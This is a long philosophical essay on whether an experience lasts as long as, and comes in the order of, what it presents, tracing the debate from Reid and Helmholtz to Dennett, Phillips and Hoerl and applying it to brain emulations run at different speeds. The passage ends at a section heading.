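# Does an experience last as long as what it presents? The inheritance principle and minds run at different speeds

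## What the principle says and why the speed of a computed mind puts it in question

According to the inheritance principle in the philosophy of mind, an experience has every temporal property that it presents. If someone hears one note followed by another, their experiences of the notes occur in that order, and an experience of a two-second note lasts two seconds. Philosophers and psychologists have disputed the idea since the nineteenth century, mostly with human perceivers in mind. It is also relevant to minds that a computer might run much faster or much slower than a brain.

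When a listener hears the first two words of the Beatles' "Hey Jude", "Hey" seems to come before "Jude", and "Jude", which the singer holds, seems to last longer. Hearing each word is also an event, with a time and a duration. Must the experience of "Hey" come before the experience of "Jude"? Must the experience of each word last as long as the word seems to last? Common sense suggests that the answer to both questions is yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) gives the example of a film in which 120 minutes of action on the screen produce two hours of seeing and hearing that run alongside it.

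The philosopher Ian Phillips has defended this common-sense answer at length. In *The Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014), he states the principle as "for any apparently presented temporal property, the corresponding experience itself has that temporal property", and calls this the naive view. The principle is described in terms of inheritance because, when perception goes well, a person's stream of consciousness is thought to take on the temporal structure of the events the person witnesses. Other writers speak of mirroring or matching. Izchak Miller (1984) used the name Principle of Presentational Concurrence for the closely related claim that what is presented to a mind occupies the same interval as the act of presenting it.

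Nobody proposes a principle of this kind for colour or shape. An experience of a ripe tomato is not itself red, at least in any way its subject could notice, and an experience of a square has no corners. We should therefore reject the question of which of two experiences was redder. Phillips argues that time is different because experiences manifestly begin, go on and end, and come before and after one another. An experience and its object each have a position in time and a duration, so we can sensibly ask how the two are related.

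A signal can carry information about time without using its own timing to do so. Viera (2019), in *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint*, imagines a woman named Susan who must keep track of two events that she cannot observe. One device sounds two tones in the same order as the events and with the same gap between them. Another device has two lamps. The first shines blue or green to show which event came first, and the second shines a shade between yellow and red to show how long the gap was. Susan learns as much from the lamps as from the tones, even though both lamps can shine at once. If experience works like the lamps, the inheritance principle is false.

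### Order, relative duration and absolute duration

How much the principle requires depends on which temporal properties experience presents. Three of these properties matter here, and each gives a version of the principle that someone could accept or reject separately.

| Version | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order | If a subject experiences A as before B, the experience of A comes before the experience of B. | "Hey" seems to precede "Jude", so the hearing of "Hey" precedes the hearing of "Jude". |
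| Relative duration | If a subject experiences A as twice as long as B, the experience of A lasts twice as long as the experience of B. | "Jude" seems twice as long as "Hey", so the hearing of "Jude" takes twice as long. |
| Absolute duration | If a subject experiences an event as lasting two seconds, the experience of it lasts two seconds. | "Jude" seems to last one second, so the hearing of "Jude" takes one second. |

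Let p(A) be the presented duration of an event A, which is how long A seems to last in the experience of it. Let d(A) be the clock duration of that experience, measured by a clock that travels with the subject. The absolute-duration version requires that d(A) = p(A). The relative-duration version requires only that the ratios agree, so that d(A)/d(B) = p(A)/p(B). The ratios agree whenever d(A) = k × p(A), with the same number k for every event in the comparison. If k were 3, each experience would last three times as long as its event seemed to last, so the absolute-duration version would fail and the relative-duration version would hold. The order version puts no condition on durations.

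All this assumes that experience presents absolute durations, which Phillips doubts. A listener may hear "Jude" as longer than "Hey" without hearing it as lasting any particular number of seconds. Phillips still accepts that if anyone did experience an event as lasting two seconds, the experience would have to last two seconds. On this view, the absolute-duration version of the principle is true but applies to no actual experience, and the principle matters only for succession, order, simultaneity and relative duration.

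The philosopher Geoffrey Lee, who rejects the principle, instead distinguishes three kinds of mirroring, according to Ying's *Indirect Retentionalism*. Metrical mirroring requires an experience to match what it presents in both order and duration, so a listener who hears an E for one second and then a D for one second has a one-second experience of E followed by a one-second experience of D. Topological mirroring requires them to match only in order. Structural mirroring requires only that distinct stages of what a person experiences correspond to distinct stages of the experience, in any order and of any length.

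Topological mirroring is the same as the order version, and metrical mirroring combines the order version with the absolute-duration version. Structural mirroring is weaker than either, since an experience of hearing "Jude" before "Hey" would satisfy it. Lee's list, as Ying gives it, doesn't include relative duration. This omission matters for computed minds because running a process uniformly faster shortens all its parts but preserves their relative durations.

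### What would count against the principle

People often misjudge time. They hear two sounds in the wrong order, or take one flash to last longer than another when the two are equal. These errors don't refute the inheritance principle, because it concerns apparent properties. When someone hears the sound "Hey", the sound has a length, it seems to the listener to have a length, and the listener's experience of it has a length. The principle relates how long the sound seems to last to how long the experience lasts. An illusion is a gap between how long the sound lasts and how long it seems to last. Arstila, in *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time*, treats the relation between the experienced time of events and their objective time as an issue in its own right, one that philosophers share with scientists.

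Summaries of the debate sometimes blur the difference between external events and apparent events. Ying describes mirroring as a match between experience and "external events", and on that wording any illusion of order or duration would be a counterexample. Lee's own *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014) argues against the claim Phillips defends, that experience mirrors the structure of the "apparent events".

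The principle still has consequences for illusions. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, describes the "oddball" effect, in which experimenters show a series of identical, evenly spaced stimuli and interrupt it with one that is larger, has another shape, or moves. The oddball lasts as long as the others but vividly appears to last longer. Anyone who holds the relative-duration version and takes the appearance at face value must accept that the experience of the oddball lasts longer than the experience of each of its neighbours. This is a substantial claim, and the illusion alone does not show whether it is true.

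The principle allows experience to lag behind the world, and Phillips accepts some delay. If every experience came a fifth of a second after its object, order and duration could still match perfectly. The principle also applies only to structure that the senses can detect. If two clicks are so close together that a listener hears one, the experience has no succession to inherit. Finally, presented duration differs from judged duration, which is how long a person believes something lasted. A dull afternoon may drag while it goes on but seem very short in memory, so a later report is fallible evidence about presented duration.

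The principle also runs in only one direction, from an experience of order to an order among experiences. Someone who watches the hour hand of a clock from noon until ten past has a visual experience that changes, since the hand ends up in a slightly different place, but the hand never appears to move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a more extreme case from the philosopher Barry Dainton. Five people stand in a line beside a tennis court with their eyes closed, and each in turn opens them for a moment. Five experiences of the game occur in succession, but nobody experiences the ball moving. Neither case refutes the principle. To refute the order version, a critic needs an experience that presents A as before B even though the experience of A did not come before the experience of B.

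We also cannot tell from a match between two structures which one explains the other. Phillips holds that, except in illusions, the order of events in the world helps determine the order of experience. One could hold instead that experience can present an order because its own parts come in that order. Lee described and criticised this position in 2007 under the name "cinematic view". Both positions include the principle but differ on why it is true.

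### Three models of temporal consciousness

The dispute over inheritance arose within an older one about how anyone can experience change if awareness is limited to the present moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Dainton, sorts the answers into three models. Phillips, in *The significance of temporal experience*, calls this framing helpful and influential but warns that its formulation and adequacy are much contested.

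On the cinematic model, a stream of consciousness is a rapid series of momentary or very brief experiences, each with content as static as a single frame of film. Lee used the same name for nearly the opposite view. None of the experiences in the series presents "Hey" as coming before "Jude". Philippe Chuard, who defends the model, accepts that people seem to perceive change directly but denies that they do.

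On the retentional model, an experience is momentary, or nearly so, but presents a longer stretch of time. While "Jude" sounds, a single brief experience presents both "Jude" and the "Hey" that has just passed. The idea behind the model is what Miller named the Principle of Simultaneous Awareness: to be aware of a succession, a person must be aware of all of it at one moment.

On the extensional model, the experience itself takes time and has earlier and later experiences as parts. One experience of "Hey" followed by "Jude" has hearing "Hey" as an earlier part and hearing "Jude" as a later part.

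Lee's atomic view arguably belongs with the retentional model. It holds that an experience of change has no shorter experiences as parts, and that the temporal structure lies only in what the experience presents. Atomists can accept that an experience takes some time because, as Viera points out, the brain processes that realise it do. But they deny that the experience of hearing "Hey Jude" divides into an experience of "Hey" and an experience of "Jude".

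The extensional view and the inheritance principle are different claims, though they fit together well and Viera defines extensionalism by its acceptance of mirroring. If an experience had a "Hey" part and a "Jude" part in the wrong order, or in the right order but with the wrong lengths, the extensional view would be true and the principle false. Conversely, a cinematic theorist who thinks that no experience presents any temporal property can consistently accept the principle, since there is nothing for experience to inherit. The principle does conflict with the retentional model, on which one brief experience presents a succession without containing one.

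### Emulations and the puzzle of speed

An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's processing. The computer stores a description of the brain's state, such as the voltage of each neuron and the strength of each connection. In each simulation step, it calculates what the state would be a short time later, say a tenth of a millisecond, and replaces the old description with the new one. At that step size, simulating one second of the brain's activity takes ten thousand steps.

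The hardware, not the rules that lead from one state to the next, determines how long the computer takes over each step. The speed factor of an emulation is the number of seconds of simulated brain time it completes per second of clock time. The ten thousand steps take one second at a speed factor of 1, a millisecond at 1,000, and a hundred seconds at 1/100. The puzzle depends on the large assumption that emulations have experiences at all.

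Lee uses a biological case to show why speed might matter. A person must choose between two sessions of pain, both an hour long by the clock and of the same constant intensity, but before one of them someone doubles the speed of all the processing in the person's brain. Lee takes that hour to be, in some sense, subjectively just like two ordinary hours of pain, and thinks the commonsense choice is the other session. Lee goes on to argue that this verdict doesn't depend on any intrinsic felt length of experience. The verdict is still strongly intuitive, and it distinguishes how much a person undergoes from how long that takes by the clock.

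Suppose an emulation hears "Hey Jude" twice, at a speed factor of 1 and then of 1,000, starting from the same state and receiving each bit of sound at the same step. It passes through the same states in the same order both times and would give the same answers about what it heard, so it seems to have the same experiences in a thousandth of the time. If "Jude" seems to last one second on the slow run, it seems to last one second on the fast run. Yet on the fast run the computer finishes processing "Jude" in about a millisecond, and according to the absolute-duration version, an experience that presents one second must last one second. This conflict could be resolved in three ways. Perhaps "Jude" seems a thousand times shorter on the fast run, although the emulation's states and reports are the same on both runs. Perhaps no experience, fast or slow, presents a second as such. Or the absolute-duration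 version is false. The choice is most pressing for anyone who holds the step-indexed view, on which the time a computed mind experiences depends on the steps it goes through, however much clock time they take.

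## How the principle was first stated and opposed, from Reid to Foster

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that, strictly speaking, nobody perceives one thing following another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reid held that the senses and consciousness work only at the present instant, which is too short for one thing to follow another in it. He concluded that we cannot perceive a body's motion through the senses alone, because motion is a succession of places and we need memory to know where the body was. He accepted that people can say they saw someone wave an arm, as long as they mean it loosely.

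Reid's two premises do not establish this conclusion by themselves. If every act of the senses takes place at a point, and a point has no room for a succession, it follows only that no act of the senses contains a succession. To conclude that no such act can present a succession, Reid must also assume that an experience can present a succession only if it contains one, which is the inheritance principle applied to succession. He could instead rely on his claim that the senses inform us of things only as they exist at the present moment, but that claim also requires what we perceive to share the time of our perceiving it.

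The argument shows that three claims cannot all be true: that awareness is momentary, that we perceive succession, and that an experience has the temporal properties it presents. Reid gave up the second. Someone who looks at a clock again after an hour knows from sight and memory that the hour hand has moved. C. D. Broad pointed out in 1923 that seeing the second hand move is a quite different experience. Hoerl (2013) argues in *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself, is Not a Feeling* that Reid's view cannot explain this difference, because it treats both experiences as combinations of sight and memory.

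David Hume had taken a different view in 1739. He wrote that five notes on a flute give us the idea of time, although time is not a sixth impression alongside the notes. On Lorne Falkenstein's reading, Hume thought that ideas represent things by resembling them, so an idea of time itself extends over time. Hume would then have accepted something like the inheritance principle, but because of his general view of ideas rather than anything specific to time. A century later, Hermann von Helmholtz accepted this resemblance only for time.

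### Helmholtz's copy and James's reply

Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, thought that our sensations are signs of external things, not images of them. An image has to resemble its object in some respect, while a sign only has to occur whenever the same object acts on us in the same conditions. In *The Facts of Perception* (1878), he points out that we sense the same vibrations as light through the eyes and as warmth through the skin, so what we sense depends heavily on which nerves they reach.

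Time was the exception. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist and philosopher William James quotes Helmholtz as saying that events and our perceptions of them both take place in time, so the time relations of perceptions "can furnish a true copy" of those of events. For example, the sensation of thunder follows the sensation of lightning, just as the sound reaches the observer later than the light.

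This is a cautious statement of the order version. Helmholtz says that perceptions can copy time relations, so they may sometimes fail to. He lists simultaneity, succession and the regular return of either. Regular return requires equal intervals, so it involves a little relative duration, but he makes no claim here about how long a single sensation lasts. The sensations copy the order in which light and sound arrive, not the order of events in the cloud, where the lightning causes the thunder almost at once.

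Helmholtz knew that perception takes time. He measured the speed of the nerve impulse in the 1850s and, according to *Helmholtz and the Psychophysiology of Time* (2002), then studied the timing of visual perception, publishing the final results in 1871. A constant delay would not stop an experience from lasting as long as what it presents, because it would postpone the beginning and end equally.

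How long Helmholtz held the view is less certain. Tracz's *Helmholtz on Perceptual Properties* (2018) reports Gregor Schiemann's argument that Helmholtz allowed a match in time in the first edition of his handbook on vision (1867) but denied it after 1870. If so, James was answering a view that Helmholtz had dropped. The 1878 lecture gives some reason to doubt Schiemann's reading, since Helmholtz still relates lawful succession in the world to "a similar regular succession" in our sensations. But his example is a berry that turns red and sweet at the same time, which illustrates regularity more than timing.

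James admitted that there is a natural, "almost instinctive impulse" to turn the view into an explanation of how we know about time. On this explanation, outer events produce changes in the brain in the same order, and those changes produce mental states in that order too. The mind feels its own states, so it feels their order and thereby knows the order of the events. James objected to the last step. Even if our mental states copied the order of events perfectly, "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession". A person's feelings could come in the right order without the person knowing it, so that knowledge needs a separate explanation. Hoerl raises a similar difficulty for any theory on which experience represents time by resembling it. Such a theory assumes that we are aware of the timing of our own experiences, which is no easier to explain than our awareness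 of the timing of events.

This reply doesn't contradict the inheritance principle, because experiences could come in exactly the order they present even if that fact explained nothing. But James's own theory does. He endorsed the psychologist Wilhelm Volkmann's argument that if we are to think of A and B as one after the other, "we must think them both at once", and concluded that each passing instant of consciousness pictures a stretch of time. On this theory, an instant of experience presents an order and a duration that it does not have. James thought we can distinctly take in about a dozen seconds of this stretch. He based that figure on an experiment in which listeners could grasp up to forty strokes of sound as a whole if they grouped them, and converted the forty strokes into seconds.

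James also suggested how the brain might do this. On his account, each stimulus leaves activity that fades over the next few seconds, so at any moment the brain contains overlapping traces of what has just happened. The amount of overlap determines how much time seems to have passed. James thought the source of our sense of time must be present at every moment of the brain process, so he ruled out the duration of the process as that source. The traces work like the coloured lamps in Viera's story of Susan, in which something other than timing carries information about timing.

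### What the slogan proves

Hoerl finds two claims in James's slogan, which other philosophers repeated in their own words. The weaker is that having successive experiences does not guarantee an experience of succession. The stronger is that an experience of succession does not consist of successive experiences. James's phrase "in and of itself" fits the weaker claim, but C. A. Strong in 1896 and H. J. Paton in 1929 left out any such qualification and seem to have meant the stronger one. An extensional theorist, who thinks that hearing each note is a part of hearing the melody, can accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger.

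The weaker claim is hard to deny. Phillips (2008), in *Perceiving Temporal Properties*, imagines a pianist playing the notes C, E and G. At a quick tempo, the listener hears the G as following the other two. With long enough gaps, the listener hears a G and at best remembers the other notes, although the three experiences still come in succession. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, went further and thought our sensations could conceivably succeed one another without our being aware of the succession at all. Phillips replies that even if this is possible, it shows only that the listener needs something more when the G sounds, not that the listener could do without having heard the C and E.

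To reach the stronger claim, James needs a reason to think that what people experience at a moment depends only on how things are at that moment. Phillips finds a possible reason in Bertrand Russell's 1921 remark that the world could logically have begun five minutes ago, complete with our apparent memories. If five minutes is possible, so is any shorter time. If we also assume that the physical state of the world at an instant fixes everyone's mental state at that instant, a person's history is not needed to explain what they experience then. An extensional theorist can accept Russell's possibility and reject that assumption. If hearing a melody is a process, like walking, the state of the world at a single instant may not settle whether it is going on.

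Hoerl thinks the truth in the slogan is that one experience can span only a limited stretch of time. Suppose the limit is about a second. In that time the second hand of a clock turns through six degrees, which we can easily see, while the hour hand turns through 1/120 of a degree, which we cannot. We learn that the hour hand has moved only by comparing separate experiences. Delia Graff Fara objected in 2001 that the second hand also moves too little to notice in a short enough interval, such as 1/36 of a second, so it should look still during every such interval, and therefore the whole time. Hoerl and Phillips answer that whether we see the hand move depends on how far it moves over the whole span of an experience. This explanation works equally well whether an experience that presents a second of motion itself lasts a second or only an instant, so the slogan, understood in this way, supports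 neither side.

### Stern and Husserl on how long perceiving takes

In 1897 the German psychologist William Stern attacked the idea that awareness is momentary. He called it a "dogma" that contents can belong to one whole of consciousness only if they exist in it at the same time. Wilhelm Wundt held that we can directly grasp a group of sounds only if the group exists in consciousness as a simultaneous whole. Stern replied that the sounds must form a whole in consciousness but don't have to be simultaneous.

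If Stern is right, Volkmann's argument fails. To hear B as following A, a listener must hear the two together, but they can be together as parts of a single act that takes time. Stern called the time such an act can span its presence-time. He gave up one of the three conflicting claims in Reid's argument, that awareness is momentary, and could keep the other two, the perception of succession and the inheritance principle. When notes seem successive, the listener's hearing of them can then be successive too. Stern's proposal allows the inheritance principle but does not prove it, because the parts of an extended act might still be longer or shorter than what they present.

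It is less clear whether Husserl accepted the principle. In lectures from 1905, quoted by Phillips, he says that "the duration of sensation and the sensation of duration are different", and that the same goes for succession. He adds that we cannot trace our idea of duration to the duration of the mental act. This objection, like James's, is about explanation, and it leaves open whether the two durations match, since one thing can differ from another, and fail to explain it, while both last two seconds. Elsewhere in the same lectures, Husserl calls it evident that perceiving a duration presupposes that the perceiving itself has duration.

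Husserl's own account of hearing a tune shows why his position on inheritance is unclear. Suppose someone sings do-re-mi. While "re" sounds, the listener has what he calls a primal impression of "re" and a retention of "do", which presents "do" as just past. Retention is part of perceiving, unlike recollecting a tune heard yesterday. When "mi" begins, "re" passes into retention and "do" sinks further back. The whole hearing therefore unfolds along with the tune, and the impression of "do" comes before that of "re". Yet each phase of the hearing presents more time than it occupies. The account fits the inheritance principle if "the experience" means the whole hearing, but conflicts with it if "the experience" means a single phase.

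The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Husserl among those who think that we are aware of a succession at one moment. Hoerl finds that description misleading. Husserl says in one passage that a retention is not simultaneous with the "now" and that "it would make no sense to say that it is". On Hoerl's interpretation, words like "simultaneous" and "successive" do not apply to the elements of the structure that retentions belong to. Hoerl also cites Nicolas de Warren's view that Husserl rejected both the dogma of momentary experience and Stern's alternative to it. Hoerl's reading fits the passage on retention better, but it makes it less clear what it would mean for such a structure to match or fail to match a tune.

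### Why Miller's two principles conflict

Miller's 1984 study of Husserl turns this disagreement into a direct conflict between two principles, simultaneous awareness and presentational concurrence. Suppose someone watches a traffic light shine red for a second and then green for a second. According to presentational concurrence, presenting this change takes as long as the change itself, two seconds. According to simultaneous awareness, in Phillips's short form, the watcher must be aware of the whole change at one moment. A moment is shorter than two seconds, so we must reject one of the principles or agree with Reid that nobody perceives the change.

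Miller's wording of simultaneous awareness is looser, requiring that an awareness of succession derive from "simultaneous features of the structure of that awareness". Shaun Gallagher has pointed out that Miller's discussion sometimes conflates two ideas: that an awareness of succession rests on features that exist at the same time, and that an awareness can be instantaneous. If we accept the first idea but not the second, a single awareness could last two seconds and present both the red and the green throughout. Its total length would match that of the change, but such a match is little evidence that the parts match. The red light lasted one second and the presentation of it lasts two, so concurrence fails for the red taken alone. The order version fails too, since the awareness of red doesn't come before the awareness of green.

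Concurrence is the more intuitive of the two principles, yet many philosophers and psychologists gave it up. One reason was that simultaneous awareness explains what turns a series of experiences into an experience of a series, the question raised by James's slogan. But Stern's extended act offers an explanation too, so the question by itself gives no reason to prefer simultaneous awareness.

### Mellor on order and Foster on duration

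Hugh Mellor, a Cambridge philosopher of time, argued for the order version in *Real Time* (1981) without relying on how experience seems from the inside. Suppose someone sees event A precede event B. Mellor reasoned that seeing A must affect seeing B, or the person would have two unrelated sightings and perceive no order between the events. The direction of this influence makes A seem to come first. Causes come before their effects, so the person sees A before seeing B. Like Phillips later, Mellor contrasted time in this respect with colour and shape.

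The argument depends on the claim that only this kind of influence can fix the order a person perceives. Susan's lamps put that in doubt. A device could determine which event came first by comparing two time-stamped records, and its lamp would shine the right colour even if the device read the later record first. If the brain can do something similar, a person could see A as before B without having seen A first. The argument also has no bearing on duration, since a cause can precede its effect by any length of time.

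The Oxford philosopher John Foster did make a claim about duration, starting from a puzzle about repetition. Suppose a listener can take in three notes of a scale together. One experience presents the first, second and third notes, the next presents the second, third and fourth, and the one after that the third, fourth and fifth. All three experiences present the third note, but the listener hears it only once. In 1979 Foster proposed that each experience takes time, and that neighbouring experiences share parts to the same extent that the patterns they present overlap. Hearing the third note is then a single event that is part of several longer experiences. Russell had suggested a similar arrangement in 1915.

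A follower of Husserl can explain differently why the listener does not hear the third note repeated. On this view, the note appears as present, then as just past, then as a little further past, so the listener has several experiences of it but only one of it as sounding now. Foster's solution is simpler because it needs no special ways of appearing past, but the puzzle can be solved without it.

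Overlap also doesn't imply that an experience lasts as long as what it presents, since the shared parts would still line up if every experience lasted half as long. Foster nevertheless held, in *The Immaterial Self* (1991), that an experience of succession fills a period of real time as long as the period it presents. Ordinary listening offers this some support. If someone follows an hour of music without gaps or repeats, and it seems to last an hour, then the hearing must on average take as long as the music seems to take. But hearing a particular note could still take more or less time than the note seems to last, and the average matches only because the listener keeps pace with a performance that lasts an hour.

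Barry Dainton adopted the overlap theory in *Stream of Consciousness* (2000), though without Foster's division between an act of awareness and its contents. He also accepted concurrence, writing that when he hears the notes C, D and E, "my experiencing of the succession does seem to run concurrently" with the succession he hears. Michael Tye thought this remark contained "a serious confusion" between an experience and what it represents. Just as the word "red" need not be red, an experience of a three-second tune need not last three seconds.

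Tye's distinction shows that an experience does not automatically last as long as what it presents, but the two durations could still match. Dainton was also describing how the hearing seems, not deducing its length from the length of the tune. The more serious difficulty is that if listeners can tell how long their hearing lasts only by attending to how long the tune seems to last, they would give the same description whether or not the hearing took that long. Phillips, who later revived Helmholtz's claim, treats this dependence as a reason to believe that the durations match.

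## Must experiences come in the order of the events they present?

By the time Phillips took up Helmholtz's claim, most philosophers of mind thought the American philosopher Daniel Dennett had refuted it. Dennett made his case in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and again, with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne, in *Time and the Observer* (1992). They distinguished the time at which a representation occurs from the time it represents. The two can differ over long periods, as when someone remembers breakfast at midnight. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought they can also differ over fractions of a second, and in perception as well as memory.

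Suppose someone sees a flash and then hears a bang. On Dennett's view, the flash seems to come first because the person's experience represents it as coming first, and the representation of the flash need not itself occur first. Similarly, the sentence "The bang came after the flash" mentions the bang first but still gets the order right. If experience can represent order in the same way, the order version of the inheritance principle is false.

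Twenty-eight commentators responded to the 1992 article, and Phillips found only one, Mark Rollins, who questioned whether the time of an experience can differ from the time it presents, although hardly any of them accepted Dennett and Kinsbourne's theory of consciousness. Another commentator, Michel Treisman, compared time with colour, saying that beige was the colour of his word processor, not of his sensation. Lee similarly argued in 2007 that the cinematic view rests on confusing a content with its vehicle, which is the state that bears the content. On the cinematic view, experience presents an order because its own parts come in that order.

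Phillips answers that the principle involves no confusion, because to claim that the structure of an experience matches that of the events as they appear is to treat them as two structures. Someone who says that the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature has not mistaken mercury for heat. Phillips accepts that Dennett's alternative is logically coherent, and criticises Rebecca Roache for calling it a contradiction. But the distinction can be coherent even if the two structures never differ. Ned Block, another of the commentators, thought Dennett and Kinsbourne "certainly correct" because Kant had distinguished apprehending a succession from a succession of apprehensions. Phillips replies that Kant's distinction is between two concepts, and leaves open whether we could apprehend a succession without a succession of apprehensions.

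Dennett also compared experience to novels, letters, pictures and films, all of which can represent events as happening in one order while presenting them in another. Phillips objects that novels, letters and pictures are poor models for experience because, unlike experience, they have no temporal structure of their own. Films do have one, but Phillips thinks they support his view. Kendall Walton defines motion pictures as pictures whose temporal properties contribute to what they represent. In *The Rules of Attraction*, a shot of an aeroplane runs backwards to mark a step back in the story. The order of the story differs from the order on the screen, but the shot depicts an aeroplane flying backwards, with the stages of that flight in the order in which they appear.

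A film can represent the order of events by showing them in that order. Speech also takes time, but the sentence about the bang and the flash shows that it can represent order without copying it. Neither comparison helps unless we already know whether experience is more like a film or a sentence. Finding out when things happen in the brain wouldn't settle the matter by itself either. Phillips's claim is about experience as the subject undergoes it, and he says it implies nothing about the timing of neural events unless a further theory connects the two.

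### What people can tell about the order of their own experiences

Phillips bases his positive case on introspection. He suggests asking yourself, the next time a traffic light changes from amber to red, whether your experience of the amber light came before your experience of the red. Similarly, when someone knocks twice at the door, you can ask whether your experience of the first knock lasted longer than your experience of the second. He predicts that you will answer both questions easily and correctly. If so, people have some awareness of the temporal structure of their own experience, even though they gain it by attending to lights and knocks.

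In his doctoral thesis, *Experience and Time*, Phillips (2009) argues that the temporal structure of experience cannot systematically differ from that of its apparent objects. He relies on three claims. The first is that experience has a temporal structure. The second is that we judge this structure only by judging the temporal structure of the apparent objects. The third is that anyone who has a certain kind of experience is in a position to know that they are having it. Suppose that a person's experience of a bang came before their experience of a flash, although the flash seemed to come first. On reflection, they would judge by the apparent events and wrongly conclude that the experience of the flash came first. No further reflection could correct them, so they would not be in a position to know what kind of experience they were having, contrary to the third claim. Phillips says that critics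 who disagree must think of us as "alienated from our own experience" where time is concerned.

Most critics prefer to say that we learn nothing about the timing of experience from introspection, rather than that introspection misleads us. On this view, which philosophers call transparency, a person who tries to attend to an experience finds only the things experienced. In Tye's example, someone looking at the Pacific finds its intense blue in the ocean and not in their seeing. Phillips thinks that this point about colour cannot be extended to time, because experience has a temporal structure but no colour. He also thinks that the critics must explain why the question about the two knocks makes sense.

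Frischhut (2012), in *The Experience of Temporal Passage*, agrees that time is special in this way but sees no clear reason why an experience could not differ in structure from what it represents. The special standing of time explains why we can ask whether the two structures match, but it doesn't settle whether they do.

Frischhut was replying to Sean Kelly, who thought it made no sense to be aware of a duration at an instant. Kelly argued that someone who heard the notes C, D and E all at one moment would hear a chord, not a tune. But Broad had already suggested that a momentary experience could present the three notes with different degrees of what he called presentedness, the most for the note now sounding and the least for the one furthest back. The notes would then seem spread out in time although the experience was not. Critics complained that Broad didn't say enough about what presentedness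 is, but Frischhut thinks the general idea is simple enough to show that Kelly's objection fails.

In *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency*, Frischhut examines Phillips's argument, which would rule out a group of theories without any experiment if it succeeded. Frischhut argues that it fails, and explores the possibility that we have no introspective access to how long our experiences last. In that case, people who answer the question about the two knocks would be describing the knocks, not their experiences of them.

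Even Hoerl, who defends a version of the extensional view, denies that introspection supports it. *Transparency, Time, and Perspective* (Hoerl 2018) argues that how a group of objects looks depends on where we see them from, but that experience has no such viewpoint in time. *Comments on Christoph Hoerl's "Experience and Time"* (Elliot Carter 2018) quotes him as saying that a description of how we experience temporal properties has "no scope" for separating those properties from a point in time from which we experience them. So when people introspect on the timing of their experience, they find only the timing of events.

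According to *Symposium on Christoph Hoerl's "Experience and Time"*, Hoerl thinks that Phillips and Matthew Soteriou, who holds a similar view, contradict themselves. They say that we cannot tell the timing of an experience apart from the apparent timing of its object, but also that we can attend directly to the timing of the experience. Louise Richardson offered a defence based on an old theory of perception, on which we see an orange by seeing an orange-coloured item in the mind, called a sense datum. A believer in sense data could say that we are aware of the fruit's colour and the sense datum's colour in one act, though we cannot tell the two colours apart. Perhaps we are aware of the timing of an event and of our experience of it in the same way. Hoerl replies that someone who could not tell the two colours apart could never learn by introspection that there were sense data, and would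 need some other reason to believe in them. Likewise, attending to the amber light tells me when my experience occurred only if I already believe that the light and the experience coincide in time.

Viera reaches a similar result by asking how experiences get their content. Phillips held in 2010 that experience is a matter of how things seem, so an experience that seems on reflection to have a certain order has that order. Viera argues that if we infer the order of our experiences from what they present, the inference is safe only if no experience could present an order without having it. Many theories of content do not guarantee this, as Susan's lamps illustrate. A paint swatch represents a colour by having it, and if experience represented time in the same way, the inference would be sound. But the only reason to think it does is the belief that experience matches its objects in time, which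 is what Phillips set out to show.

I think these objections succeed against the claim that introspection proves the order version. The traffic light example is also weak because an amber light usually lasts several seconds, and nobody disputes that the experience of seeing it come on precedes the experience of seeing red. Dennett's claim is about much shorter intervals, where the order of experiences is hardest to judge. Hoerl suspects that there may be a better argument for the extensional view, perhaps that only an experience that unfolds alongside its objects could put us in such close touch with the present moment, but has not worked it out.

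### The rabbit on the forearm

Dennett's main evidence came from experiments in which a later stimulus alters how people experience an earlier one. Psychologists call these effects postdictive. Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick published the best-known case in 1972. They delivered fifteen taps to a person's arm, each lasting two milliseconds. The first five landed at the wrist, the next five 10 centimetres nearer the elbow, and the last five 10 centimetres beyond that. People felt the taps at roughly even distances from the wrist up the arm, as though a small animal were hopping along it, and the effect became known as the cutaneous rabbit. It occurred only when the gaps between taps were shorter than 200 milliseconds, and gaps of 40 to 60 milliseconds worked best.

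When only the first five taps arrive, people correctly feel all of them at the wrist, but in the full series they feel the second tap a little way up the arm. The first tap away from the wrist is the sixth, which comes 240 milliseconds after the second if the taps are 60 milliseconds apart. So where people feel the second tap depends on taps that come later.

The illusion affects where the taps seem to fall, but they still seem to come in the order they actually do. The illusion itself therefore does not conflict with the order version, though some explanations of it do. What does a person feel just after the second tap, before the sixth has arrived?

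Rick Grush answers that the person feels the tap at the wrist. A few taps later, the person no longer remembers this and instead has a perceptual state that presents an ongoing series of taps, the second of which was slightly up the arm. Dennett and Kinsbourne called explanations of this kind Orwellian, after the officials in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who rewrite old newspapers. Phillips thinks Orwellian explanations clearly abandon the inheritance principle, but this seems too sweeping. If people felt the taps at the wrist in the right order and then merely misremembered where they had been, only their memory would be at fault. Grush's model conflicts with the order version because the revised state is itself a perception, which presents the second tap and the latest one together but presents the second as earlier.

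Dainton's explanation avoids this. He thinks conscious experience lags about a hundred milliseconds behind events, which gives the brain time to take later stimuli into account. The person then experiences the second tap only once, already in the wrong place. Dennett and Kinsbourne called this kind of explanation Stalinesque, after show trials that present a false version of events from the start. It is compatible with the order version, which allows for delay.

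A delay of a hundred milliseconds is too short for the rabbit, which needs at least 240 milliseconds at the slower tapping rate, plus time for processing. Phillips estimates that the full range of postdictive effects would need upwards of 300. Dennett objected that people respond under conscious control almost as fast as is physically possible, which they could not do if consciousness were delayed that long. Phillips is unsure what evidence Dennett had in mind and notes that its existence is controversial. Viera reports that Dainton has a further defence in research suggesting that the brain processes visual information for action separately from information for experience, so a fast response might not have to wait for an experience.

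Dennett and Kinsbourne rejected the choice. They thought both explanations wrongly assume that a content becomes conscious at a definite moment, so no fact could decide between them over such short times. Phillips also rejects the choice, but his reason still allows experiences to have a real order.

### Can what I feel now depend on what I feel next?

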